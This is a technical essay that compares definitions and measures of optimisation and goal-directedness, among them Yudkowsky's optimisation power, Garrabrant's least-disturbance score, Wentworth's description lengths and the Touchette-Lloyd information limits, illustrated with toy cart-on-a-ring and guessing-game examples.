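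If the observer accepts that choice, the condition excludes the ball, the black hole and the metal bar, because physical law fixes the force or the flow of heat. It also excludes the cap, because the material's stiffness fixes how hard it pushes back. It separates the chess device from the glass dome, since the device could have moved its arm differently as the hand approached. The solver passes, because nothing in arithmetic stops a machine from writing the wrong number in its memory. An observer cannot use the condition to tell whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird. The liver still requires the further test described above, because its activity and the bank balance are also independent variables, but there is no compensation between them.

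### A separate engine and a changeable target

Flint describes optimizing systems along two further dimensions. One is duality, the extent to which an observer can identify one part of the system as the engine of optimisation and another as its object. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. The robot can cope with many changes to the vase, but cutting a single one of its wires may disable it. Similarly, the level ring's controller is an engine that acts on the cart, and a thermostat and its heater are an engine that acts on the air in the room.

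Duality is a poor test for goals. An observer could call the tilted track an engine and the cart its object. A tree has no separate engine, yet it grows towards its full size after losing branches and can sprout again from a stump. Flint uses the tree to argue that optimisation does not require a separate optimiser. An engine also doesn't have to be fragile. A controller with a spare that takes over when it breaks would survive damage that stops an ordinary one, and it would be no less a controller.

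Retargetability separates the two rings better. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing the stored number from 3 to 6 in the level ring's controller would bring the cart to 6 from every start. Flint's robot is also retargetable, but his ball is not, because moving the lowest point of a valley means moving a lot of earth. The tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells.

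A person can change the temperature a thermostat maintains by turning the dial or tampering with the sensor. If the sensor reads two degrees too low, the room ends up two degrees warmer than the setting. If someone half closes the radiator valve, the heating runs for longer and the room still reaches the old temperature, as long as enough heat gets through. Finding where a small change alters the target therefore gives a clue to where the system represents it.

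A system can still be easy to retarget without steering, or hard to retarget even though it steers. If the tilted track balanced on a fine pivot, a grain of sand might tip it the other way and move the lowest point, giving the cart a new target without any controller. A thermostat with a sealed dial and a protected sensor would be very hard to retarget, but it would keep a room warm as well as before. Retargetability measures how easily someone can redirect a system, which is useful to know about a robot, but it is a less reliable guide to whether the system was steering.

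### Counting kinds of disturbance

Flint ranks the robot above the ball because it resists more kinds of disturbance. This way of ranking works well when one system can withstand everything the other can and more, but that is rare. Even the robot has weaknesses the ball lacks, since Flint points out that there are many microscopic ways to break the robot and few to stop the ball from rolling. Similarly, losing a piece might stop a computer altogether, while a metal bar that lost a piece of similar size would go on evening out its temperature.

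In the ring examples, the result depends heavily on which disturbance is chosen. Suppose a barrier stands between positions 5 and 6. On the level ring, where the controller can only move the cart forward, carts that start at 4 or 5 get stuck at 5. On the tilted ring, where carts roll down to position 0, a cart that starts at 5 gets stuck because its path down runs through 6 and 7. A cart that starts at 4, the highest point, gets stuck only if it rolls towards 5 instead of 3, so the slope does at least as well as the controller. A power cut stops the controller and the thermostat but doesn't affect the slope. Tipping the track makes the cart on the tilted ring roll to a new lowest point, while a controller with a strong enough motor still brings its cart to 3.

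The results for individual disturbances are more useful than a total count of the kinds each system withstands. They show that the slope's success depends on the shape of the track and that the controller's depends on its power supply. The total would depend on how finely the observer divides disturbances into kinds, and weighting the kinds by how often they occur would favour the slope in a town with frequent power cuts.

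### Optimisers and agents

*Defining optimization*, an essay by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, instead counts simple systems with an attractor as optimisers and reserves "agent" for a more interesting class within them. Most people find optimisation interesting because it is surprising or impressive, and these simple systems are neither. But under this policy the ball, the tilted ring and the thermostat all count as optimisers, so a definition that includes the ball is no longer a problem. The bottle cap remains a hard case because it sharply reduces the places where the water can go, yet the essay's definition is meant to exclude it.

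Distinguishing agents from other optimisers requires another criterion. A review beneath *The ground of optimization* proposes that agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds to its goal without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The reviewer, who is concerned about AI risk, argues that a class based on optimisation alone would also include infectious bacteria and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

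Suppose someone has wired the level ring's motor backwards, so that a shift of 6 moves the cart six places back. A controller that reads the position once now sends a cart from 5 to 7, and succeeds only from positions 3 and 7. A controller that reads the position again after each move still reaches 3 from every start, but only by luck, because each backward move doubles the forward distance still to go, and on a ring of eight positions three doublings always give a whole number of laps. On a ring of nine, the same controller would never reach the target unless it started there. A controller that could learn would detect that the cart had gone the wrong way, reverse its commands, and succeed on both rings.

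This criterion is much stricter than Nagel's. It doesn't distinguish the controller from the slope, since neither learns. An ordinary thermostat also fails it. The thermostat works in both large and small rooms, but if an electrician mistakenly connected it to a cooler, it would turn the cooler on when the room was cold and keep it running as the room got colder.

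## Scoring the outcome in bits: optimisation power

A system can use a controller, rather than a slope, to reach its target from every start and still achieve very little. Suppose the target on the eight-position ring is any position within two places of position 3. A cart that never moves ends there in five runs out of eight. Optimisation power measures how demanding an outcome was by comparing it with what would have happened anyway.

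### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky gave the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline distribution over them. The observer adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel review the measure in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). In notation close to theirs, the score of an outcome x is

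OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where p is the baseline distribution and the sum runs over every outcome y that is at least as good as x.

Each extra bit halves the chance that the baseline does this well. An outcome with one chance in a million scores about 20 bits, and one with one chance in a trillion scores about 40. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because many achievements are far less likely than that. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

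On the level ring, the cart stays where it started if there is no controller, and it is equally likely to start anywhere. The baseline therefore gives each final position a probability of 1/8. Ranking the positions by their distance from position 3, the shortest way round, gives these scores:

| Final position | 3 | 2 or 4 | 1 or 5 | 0 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions at least as good | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
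| Score in bits | 3 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0 |

A different ranking gives different scores. The controller can only move the cart forward, so an observer might rank positions by how many places forward the cart still has to go. Position 2 would then score 2 bits, because only positions 2 and 3 rank that high, and position 4 would drop from 1.4 bits to zero. As with a target set, the observer has to choose the ranking before seeing the result. Otherwise they could rank any sequence of 30 coin flips first and give it a score of 30 bits.

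The score differs from the fall in entropy, although both are 3 bits when the cart always ends at position 3. A controller that always took the cart to position 2 would also lower the entropy by 3 bits, but would score only 1.4 bits.

A process can also score bits by luck. An uncontrolled cart scores whenever it happens to start near position 3, and it averages 0.95 bits over many runs. The worn controller, which reaches position 3 in half the runs, averages 1.83 bits. Anyone who averages scores should therefore compare the result with the baseline's average, here 0.95 bits, rather than with zero.

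The maximum score also depends on the problem. Nothing can score more than 3 bits on this ring, however sophisticated, because the baseline reaches the best outcome in one run out of eight. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a machine whose only goal is to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. Even if the machine vaporised the coin and searched the universe to make sure it was gone, it would score only about 1 bit.

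Scores from independent runs add up because their probabilities multiply. Four runs that all end at position 3 score a total of 12 bits. This total measures how much the controller has done. It can grow with each run even if the controller is no more powerful, so the average per run is better for comparing two controllers.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an engineer fits the tilted ring with a controller strong enough to push the cart uphill and hold it at position 3. Without the controller, the cart would always end at position 0, so that position has all the baseline probability. Ending at position 0 scores 0 bits, because the baseline always does that well. Ending at position 3 has a baseline probability of zero, so its score is infinite. On the level ring, ending at the same position scored 3 bits.

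On a real slope, friction can trap the cart at position 3. If that happens in one run out of 1,024, the controller's score is 10 bits, and if it happens in one run out of a million, the score is about 20. Very high scores usually depend on estimating how often something very rare happens, which few people can do accurately.

An observer can also score the slope by treating the tilt as the process being judged and position 0 as its target. Without the tilt, the track is level and the baseline is uniform, so the slope scores 3 bits in every run. The controller on the level ring also scores 3 bits, so optimisation power, like the fall in entropy, can't distinguish steering from settling.

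The baseline also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose the observer knows that the cart on the level ring started at 5 and would have stayed there without the controller. Reaching 3 is then impossible under the baseline, so it scores infinitely many bits. If the cart is instead known to have started at 3, ending there scores zero. The score of 3 bits comes from treating all eight starts together, so anyone reporting it should state which starting states the baseline covers.

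A comment beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the more practical example of a robot built to tidy a room. The builder believes the room would have only a one in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The score is the same even if the builder is certain that the robot will succeed, because the probability concerns the room without the robot. The commenter suggests that people who dislike talk of imaginary worlds can treat the score as the result of a controlled experiment, in which they set up the same mess twice and record what happens with the robot and then without it.

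An experiment of this kind works well only for low scores. If the room is untidy at the end of all 20 trials without the robot, the baseline probability could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the trials support a score of only about 2.8 bits. Supporting a score of 11 bits would take about 6,100 trials. For scores higher than that, the observer needs a model of how the room would behave without the robot.

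Counting outcomes and treating them all as equally likely may seem more objective, but it is also a choice of baseline, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Another comment describes a list with "the laws of physics continue to hold" at the top, followed by a vast number of ways in which they might break. Counting all the entries equally is a very poor baseline in this case, because every ordinary event gets an enormous score under this ranking.

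Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, objects that building the baseline requires the observer to have found the agent already. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive at the airport. The natural baseline has the friend turning at random at each junction, but Demski points out that the visitor doesn't believe this, since the visitor expects the turns to lead to the airport. To get the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping every other belief, and there is no general recipe for doing that without first identifying which part of the world is the agent. Demski concludes that the measure can be used to check a judgement that something is an agent, but not to find agents in the first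 place.

The score depends heavily on what we assume would happen without the friend. Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three exits each, which gives 59,049 routes, and 20 of them reach the airport in time. Against random turning, arriving in time scores 11.5 bits. If the car would stay parked without the friend, so it never arrives, the score is infinite. If a taxi driver who is on time in 95 per cent of trips would take over, the score is 0.07 bits. Each score is a reasonable answer to a different question. The first measures what the choice of turns achieved, the second what having a driver achieved, and the third what this driver achieved over another.

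Demski's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to scan a system for agents by computing scores. It matters less when someone has already picked out a controller, can disconnect it, and wants to know how much difference it makes. Demski's alternative avoids the artificial baseline by using the observer's actual beliefs. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, on learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This gives a yes or no answer, but it also allows some ranking. If Alice would follow either Bob or Carol when she knows only that person's choice, but would follow Carol rather than Bob when she knows both, she considers Carol the better of the two.

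### Surprise, difficulty and effort

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco, but pressing the first earns a vastly higher score. The reader also pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score may mostly reflect their location.

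Defenders of the score usually say that it measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. Someone in the same discussion gave this answer to a related worry, that a programmer who knows in advance what an optimisation program will find would have to give it a score of zero. The programmer's knowledge doesn't matter, because the score measures how surprising the result would be without the program. Similarly, in the button example, the best possible world would be astonishing if nobody were trying to bring it about, so the high score doesn't imply that pressing the button was difficult.

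The defence is sound, but it limits what the score can show. To measure only the person's choice of button, an observer can use a baseline in which somebody presses one of the two at random. The better button then scores 1 bit and the taco scores nothing, which seems about right for a choice between two. The remaining bits are due to whoever wired up the first button. A baseline that makes tacos rarer in deserts deals with the other example. The reader had anticipated this and replied that finding the correct default distribution is the entire problem, since it already requires knowing what makes one task harder than another. That seems true of difficulty in general, but much less true of a single controller that an experimenter can switch off.

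A harder task can even score lower on optimisation power than an easier one. Another reader compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits against random output, yet a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is far harder.

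Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once. For a mind that could only try random outputs and check whether each one passed, the first task would be much harder than the second. He therefore treats human impressiveness as a more complicated idea that one would have to build from optimisation power and facts about how people search. In the essay he mentions the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine has to find good moves again in every game, so the amount of work depends on whether one counts the programmers' work or the machine's.

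The score also leaves out the effort needed to reach the outcome. A program that tries every possibility gets the same score as one that finds the answer immediately, if both finish in time. Critics of the measure have pointed out that engineers normally compare optimisation methods by the number of trials, the time taken or the expense. Anyone assessing a system's efficiency should record these separately.

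Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence for an optimiser. A comment beneath his essay objects that this resembles a common mistake about p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if there is no real effect. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the outcome is with an optimiser than without one. If every optimiser that might be present achieves at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though the baseline does that well only once in 1,024 runs. The same problem arises on a small scale in the level ring. A cart that ends at position 2 scores 1.4 bits, but the working controller can't have been steering it, because that controller always reaches 3.

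### Using utilities instead of rankings

A ranking orders outcomes without recording how far apart they are. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure to distinguish these two cases.

A utility function holds the missing information. It gives each outcome a number so that the person whose preferences it describes always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes none of these preferences. The choice of scale is therefore arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a measure of optimisation should not depend on it.

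Because Yudkowsky's measure ignores utilities, it can give a higher score to a process with lower expected utility when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and the baseline makes them equally likely. One process always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and it scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another produces the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome half the time. Its expected utility is only 2, so someone with these preferences would choose the first process, but the second has a higher average score of half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

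Altair answers that optimisation has nothing to do with utilities. On his view, a system optimises when its state moves up an ordering, and only agents that choose between uncertain prospects need utilities. A comment beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates this with five states, A to E, in order from worst to best. An agent in state C may have to choose between a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and one with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. The ordering alone can't settle that choice, but a process such as natural selection never has to make it. If Altair is right, the 0.79 bits don't show a fault in the measure, because a ranking of states doesn't determine which gamble is better.

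Altair had earlier tried to use utilities himself. In 2012 he tentatively defined optimisation as the rate at which expected utility changes, divided by the size of the expected utility. For a single step, this means dividing the gain by the baseline's expected utility. In the example, the baseline's expected utility is 2.33, so getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.67 divided by 2.33, or 0.29. Adding 10 to all three utilities changes no preference but lowers the score to 0.05.

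MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome upwards. Their score is minus the logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. It no longer depends on the scale, but they rejected it because adding a terrible, impossible outcome to the list changes the score.

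They describe the score as falling towards zero in that case, but the definition gives a different result. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what it would be under Yudkowsky's original measure. The score is therefore still sensitive to an outcome that has no chance of occurring. The worst outcome also contributes nothing to the total, so the second best of three always scores zero however close it is to the best, which is the case the utilities were supposed to improve.

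### Six requirements and what they leave

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end. They listed formal properties that a good measure should have and looked for a measure that had them all. The measure is a function of the baseline distribution, the distribution that the process achieves, and the utility function. They asked for six properties:

- **Continuity.** Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
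- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- **Invariance under translation.** So does adding the same number to every utility.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** A process that leaves expected utility at its baseline value scores zero.
- **Strict monotonicity.** Of two processes with the same baseline, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
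- **Convex-linearity.** If someone chooses between two processes at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

Continuity needs an exception for utility functions that rate every outcome equally. Without it, every utility function would have to score zero, because shrinking a function towards zero doesn't change its score.

Yudkowsky's measure has only three of the six properties: the two kinds of invariance and convex-linearity. It fails the zero requirement, since the uncontrolled cart averages 0.95 bits, and the gamble on the extremes shows that it also fails monotonicity. It is also discontinuous. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, when its score drops to 0.58.

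The six requirements together allow very little. Convex-linearity means that the score of a process is the average of a fixed score for each outcome. By strict monotonicity, these outcome scores must put all gambles in the same order as the utilities do. A theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern implies that they must then be the utilities themselves, apart from a change of scale. The zero requirement settles where the scale starts. The measure therefore has to take the form

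OP = a × (expected utility achieved − expected utility under the baseline),

where a is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the process achieves.

One possible choice is to divide by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The certain middle outcome then scores 0.67/4, or 0.17, and the gamble on the extremes scores −0.08. The signs and the order are right, but they already follow from the expected utilities. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also asked informally that a measure be interesting and not weird, meaning that it should offer some insight that expected utility does not, just as information offers insight that probability does not. They regard their result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet this requirement along with the other six. It is not a proof, because a clever choice of a might still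 be useful.

The requirements are open to doubt. One reader compared two ways to maximise income, taking a menial job or robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. Both views are reasonable, but one seems to concern how hard the result was to get and the other how good it is. Requiring strict monotonicity means choosing to measure how good the result is.

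### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, also a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His score is the size of the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would give a result at least as good as the one achieved. If the change is measured by KL divergence, the score is the smallest value of D(p‖p′), where p is the baseline and p′ is any distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the one achieved.

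Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad, and a process raises the probability of the good one from 50 to 90 per cent. The least disturbance that achieves as much goes exactly to 90 per cent, so the score is

0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂ (0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

Because the score uses the smallest disturbance, unnecessary changes don't raise it. Suppose all that matters on the level ring is whether the cart ends at 3. The worn controller gets it there in half the runs and scores 0.46 bits. A controller that reached 3 in half the runs and always left the cart at 7 in the others would depart much further from the uniform baseline, but it would also score 0.46 bits, because the extra disturbance doesn't make the cart more likely to end at 3.

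A process that makes things worse gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to its baseline. Lowering the probability of the good outcome from 50 to 10 per cent scores −0.53 bits. This is smaller in size than the 0.74 bits for the opposite change because the KL divergence now runs from the achieved distribution instead of the baseline.

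The direction is more awkward for a process that always succeeds. A controller that always ends at position 3 scores infinitely many bits, because it rules out positions that the baseline allows. Yudkowsky's measure gives it 3 bits. Reversing the direction would also give 3 bits here, and 0.53 bits for the change from 50 to 90 per cent. Garrabrant's version suits processes that sometimes fail. If a process appears never to fail, its score depends on its estimated failure rate.

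A measure that is not convex-linear cannot score a single outcome. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, either leaves the probability of the good outcome at 50 per cent or raises it to 90. The average of the two scores is 0.37 bits. But the combined process produces the good outcome in 70 per cent of runs, and raising the probability from 50 to 70 per cent scores only 0.13 bits. An observer therefore has to estimate the probabilities from many runs before calculating a score, whereas Yudkowsky's formula can be applied to a single run.

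The measures disagree about the earlier example, in which the utilities are 0, 3 and 4 and the baseline is uniform:

| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Even gamble on the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's score, in bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Share of utility above the worst, in bits | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gain divided by the range of utilities | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant's score, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

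Of the three measures in bits, only Garrabrant's ranks the processes the same way as expected utility. Its value of 0.14 bits comes from a distribution that gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This distribution has the same expected utility as getting the middle outcome with certainty, but is much closer to the baseline.

### Wentworth's description lengths

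John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utilities to bits in another way. An efficient code uses short descriptions for common things and long ones for rare things, as Morse code does with letters. If a model gives an outcome the probability q, the best code for that model describes the outcome in −log₂ q bits. Wentworth proposes that optimising a system means making its state shorter to describe in a code chosen beforehand. For example, if the code is based on a model in which a finished house is likely and a pile of lumber is unlikely, builders shorten the description by turning the lumber into a house.

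Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes provides such a code. Dividing 2 to the power of each outcome's utility by the sum of these powers gives probabilities that add up to 1. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the powers are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25. The model's probabilities are therefore 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so a process that maximises expected utility also minimises the average description length, and vice versa.

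Wentworth also splits the average description length into the entropy of the outcomes that actually occur and the KL divergence of their distribution from the model's. (A reader pointed out that the essay has the two distributions in the wrong order in its divergence, and that some minus signs are missing.) The certain middle outcome has no entropy and a divergence of 1.64 bits. The gamble on the extremes has the same divergence but 1 bit of entropy, so its average description takes 2.64 bits. In this example, the gamble is worse only because it is less predictable. When the entropy is fixed, maximising expected utility amounts to making the world resemble the model as closely as possible.

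Utilities without an upper limit can make every description infinitely long. This happens if each extra paperclip adds one unit of utility and there can be any number of paperclips, because the powers of 2 then add up to infinity. Wentworth's solution is to compare lengths instead of stating them, so one more paperclip still saves one bit.

The equivalence holds, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel deny that it provides a useful measure of optimisation in bits. The baseline in the example needs 2.31 bits on average, so the certain middle outcome saves 0.67 bits, which equals the gain in expected utility. If someone writes the same preferences as utilities of 0, 6 and 8, the saving doubles to 1.33 bits, although the process behaves the same way. Two people could agree about every outcome and every gamble and still report different numbers of bits because they chose different scales for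 utility.

One reader suggested that the scale may have a meaning in real systems. Many systems take better options more often without always taking the best one, and the scale could record how large a difference in utility has to be before it reliably affects their choices. In reply, the reader was asked where that scale would come from. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) later defined a measure that adapts a method for inferring goals from behaviour. It can score a system against a known utility function, a class of utility functions, or a set of variables that the system might be trying to control.

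## Finding how much information the steering needed

The controller on the level ring and the slope on the tilted ring both scored 3 bits of optimisation power, but only the controller has to measure the cart's position. Noise-cancelling headphones differ from earplugs in the same way, because the headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse, while earplugs muffle sound without measuring it.

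A blind policy ignores the starting state, so the mutual information between action and starting state, I(X;C), is zero. This holds whether the policy always shifts the cart by two places or chooses the shift by rolling a die. Under a sighted policy, I(X;C) is above zero. Engineers call blind control open-loop and sighted control closed-loop.

An observer who can record the starting state and the action over many runs can calculate the mutual information between them directly. On the level ring, each starting position has its own shift, so the shift reveals the position and I(X;C) is 3 bits. But the actions are often hidden inside the system, and then the observer has to infer the mutual information from how the states changed.

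### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) sets a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove:

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;C).

Here ΔH is the fall in entropy from the starting state to the final state, H(X) − H(X′). B, the blind term, is the most entropy any blind policy could remove with the same actions, given the distribution of starting states that suits it best. Each bit of information a controller has about the starting state therefore lets it remove at most one additional bit of entropy beyond B.

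The formula can also be used as a test. If a system removes ΔH bits of entropy and ΔH is greater than B, its actions must have depended on the starting state and must share at least ΔH − B bits of information with it. Finding B requires knowing what each action does to each state, but not how the controller works.

The search for B can leave out policies that choose at random, because randomness in the action can only add uncertainty about the outcome. If the cart on the level ring always starts at 5, a fixed shift of 6 takes it to 3 every time, while a random shift could take it to any of the eight positions.

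The 2000 proof relies on the conservation of entropy in a closed system. In 2004 Touchette and Lloyd gave another that needs no physics:

1. Collect all the runs in which the controller took one particular action, c. Their starting states have entropy H(X|c).
2. In these runs the controller did the same thing every time, exactly as a blind policy would. It can't have removed more than B, so H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ B.
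3. Average this over all the actions, weighting each by how often the controller took it. The result is H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.
4. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.
5. Subtract from H(X). This gives ΔH ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|C), and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Runs that share an action have their own distribution of starting states, so B has to allow for every distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses a game to show that the simpler version is false. A computer holds a secret string of five bits, and a player enters a guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000.

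Suppose the secret is equally likely to be either of two strings, so its entropy is 1 bit. A player who sees the secret guesses correctly and removes that bit. A blind player is wrong half the time and leaves an entropy of 3.48 bits, so the best blind result on these starting states is 1 − 3.48 = −2.48 bits. If B were −2.48, a player with 1 bit of information could do no better than −1.48, but the sighted player removes 1 bit. B is actually 0, which a blind player can reach when the secret is always the same string, by entering that string.

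### Bits seen and bits removed

On the level ring every shift is one-to-one, so no blind policy lowers the entropy, and B is 0. The controller therefore needs one bit of information about the cart's position for each bit of entropy it removes.

| What the controller sees | Information in bits | Lowest final entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 |
| Odd or even, wrong in one run out of four | 0.19 | 2.81 |
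| Odd or even | 1 | 2 |
| Exact position | 3 | 0 |

A controller that detects only whether a cart's position is odd or even can move carts at even positions forward one place and leave the others alone. All the carts then end at odd positions, which leaves 2 bits of entropy. The same rule is also the best one for the unreliable sensor.

On the tilted ring, the slope takes the cart to position 0 whatever anyone does, so B is already 3 bits. The cart starts with only 3 bits, so nothing could remove more. The theorem therefore doesn't require the steering to use any information, which fits the ordinary view that the slope works without information about the cart's position.

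But a result of zero doesn't prove that a system is blind. Suppose an engineer fits the level ring with a winch that can drag the cart to position 0 from anywhere, and the controller never uses it. A blind policy could now remove 3 bits by always running the winch, so B rises from 0 to 3. The controller still reads the cart's exact position in every run, but an observer can no longer deduce this from the fall in entropy.

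If the experimenter can record the actions and play them back, a shuffling test would show whether the steering needed information about the starting position. The experimenter repeats the runs with the recorded shifts in random order, so each shift is as common as before but no longer matches the starting position. On the level ring, this leaves the final position completely uncertain, with or without the winch.

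B is negative when every available action spreads the states out. Touchette and Lloyd tested such a case on the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x) at each step. For many values of r the map is chaotic, so sequences that start close together soon separate. Their controller measures x and adjusts r slightly to keep x near a target. For a target of about 0.736, the possible values spread by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step just to stop the spread from growing.

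They simulated about 10,000 controlled sequences for each setting, and the values of x never settled more tightly than the theorem allows. The values came close to the limit with a sensor that reported x to a fixed precision, but stayed well above it with a sensor that had random errors. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar limit for controllers that act repeatedly, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the theorem from entropy to a broader class of costs.

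### The five-bit guessing game

A gentler version of the string game shows how loose the limit can be. The secret is now equally likely to be any of the 32 strings, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. A blind player can make the final string only slightly more predictable, by always entering 11111, which turns that string into 00000 whenever it comes up. A player who can see the first few bits copies them and fills in the rest with ones.

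| Bits of the secret seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy in bits | 4.94 | 4.85 | 4.64 | 4.11 | 2.83 | 0 |

The blind term is 1 bit. A blind player achieves this reduction when the secret is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, by entering 11111, which makes the final string 00000 either way. Suppose an observer knows only that a player reduced the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. Subtracting the blind term from this 2.17-bit reduction shows that the player must have had at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually saw 4 bits.

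*Proof Explained* describes two ways to close the gap. One is to also record the player's guesses. Knowing the guess leaves only about 1 bit of uncertainty about the final string, and using that figure instead of 2.83 raises the minimum to about 3 bits. The other is to change the starting states. If the secret always ends in 1, it has 4 bits of entropy, and the player who sees four bits removes all of it, so the minimum is again 3 bits. In the harsher game, where B is 0, the same change gives a minimum of 4 bits, exactly the amount of information the player has.

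Changing the starting states is usually more practical, because an observer who could record every action would have little need for the theorem. The first step of the assessment also requires many different starting states, so it can provide the data for this step.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

In the guessing game, the fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, John Wentworth asks whether there is a general limit on how much optimisation one bit of observation can add. He first conjectured that each extra bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimisation. To measure optimisation, he imagines giving the system a random goal and asks how many bits of that goal someone could work out from the outcome.

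The conjecture holds in his simplest example, where the outcome is 0 if a one-bit action matches a hidden bit and 1 if it doesn't. A system that can't see the hidden bit can't affect the odds. If it can see the bit, it can choose the outcome every time, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth then found a counterexample. In it, a channel carries a million-bit message if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds so rarely that the channel carries only about a billionth of a bit per use on average. Learning the password raises this to a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add far more than 50 bits of optimisation.

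The same thing can happen with entropy. Take 21 random bits and a rule that sets them all to zero if a one-bit action matches the first bit, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. A blind policy matches in half the runs. Whether it matched contributes 1 bit to the final entropy, and the 20 bits that stay random in the other half of the runs contribute an average of 10. The final entropy is therefore about 11 bits, so blind guessing removes about 10. A policy that sees the first bit always matches it and removes all 21, so observing one bit removes about 11 more bits of entropy than guessing blindly.

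This does not violate the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, because the blind term B is about 20 rather than 10. If the first bit were always 0 and the other 20 were random, a blind policy that always chose 0 would remove 20 bits. Adding one observed bit gives a limit of about 21, which the sighted policy reaches.

The two comparisons are useful for different purposes. Given how the 21 bits actually start out, seeing the first bit is worth 11 bits of entropy. An observer who wants to know how much the policy must have seen should use B, which gives the correct answer of 1 bit.

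*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that the number of bits unlocked has no upper limit, provided the world is already set up to allow it. In the 21-bit example, most of the optimisation comes from the rule that clears the other 20 bits. Similarly, someone who steals a bank password relies on the bank's computers to move the money.

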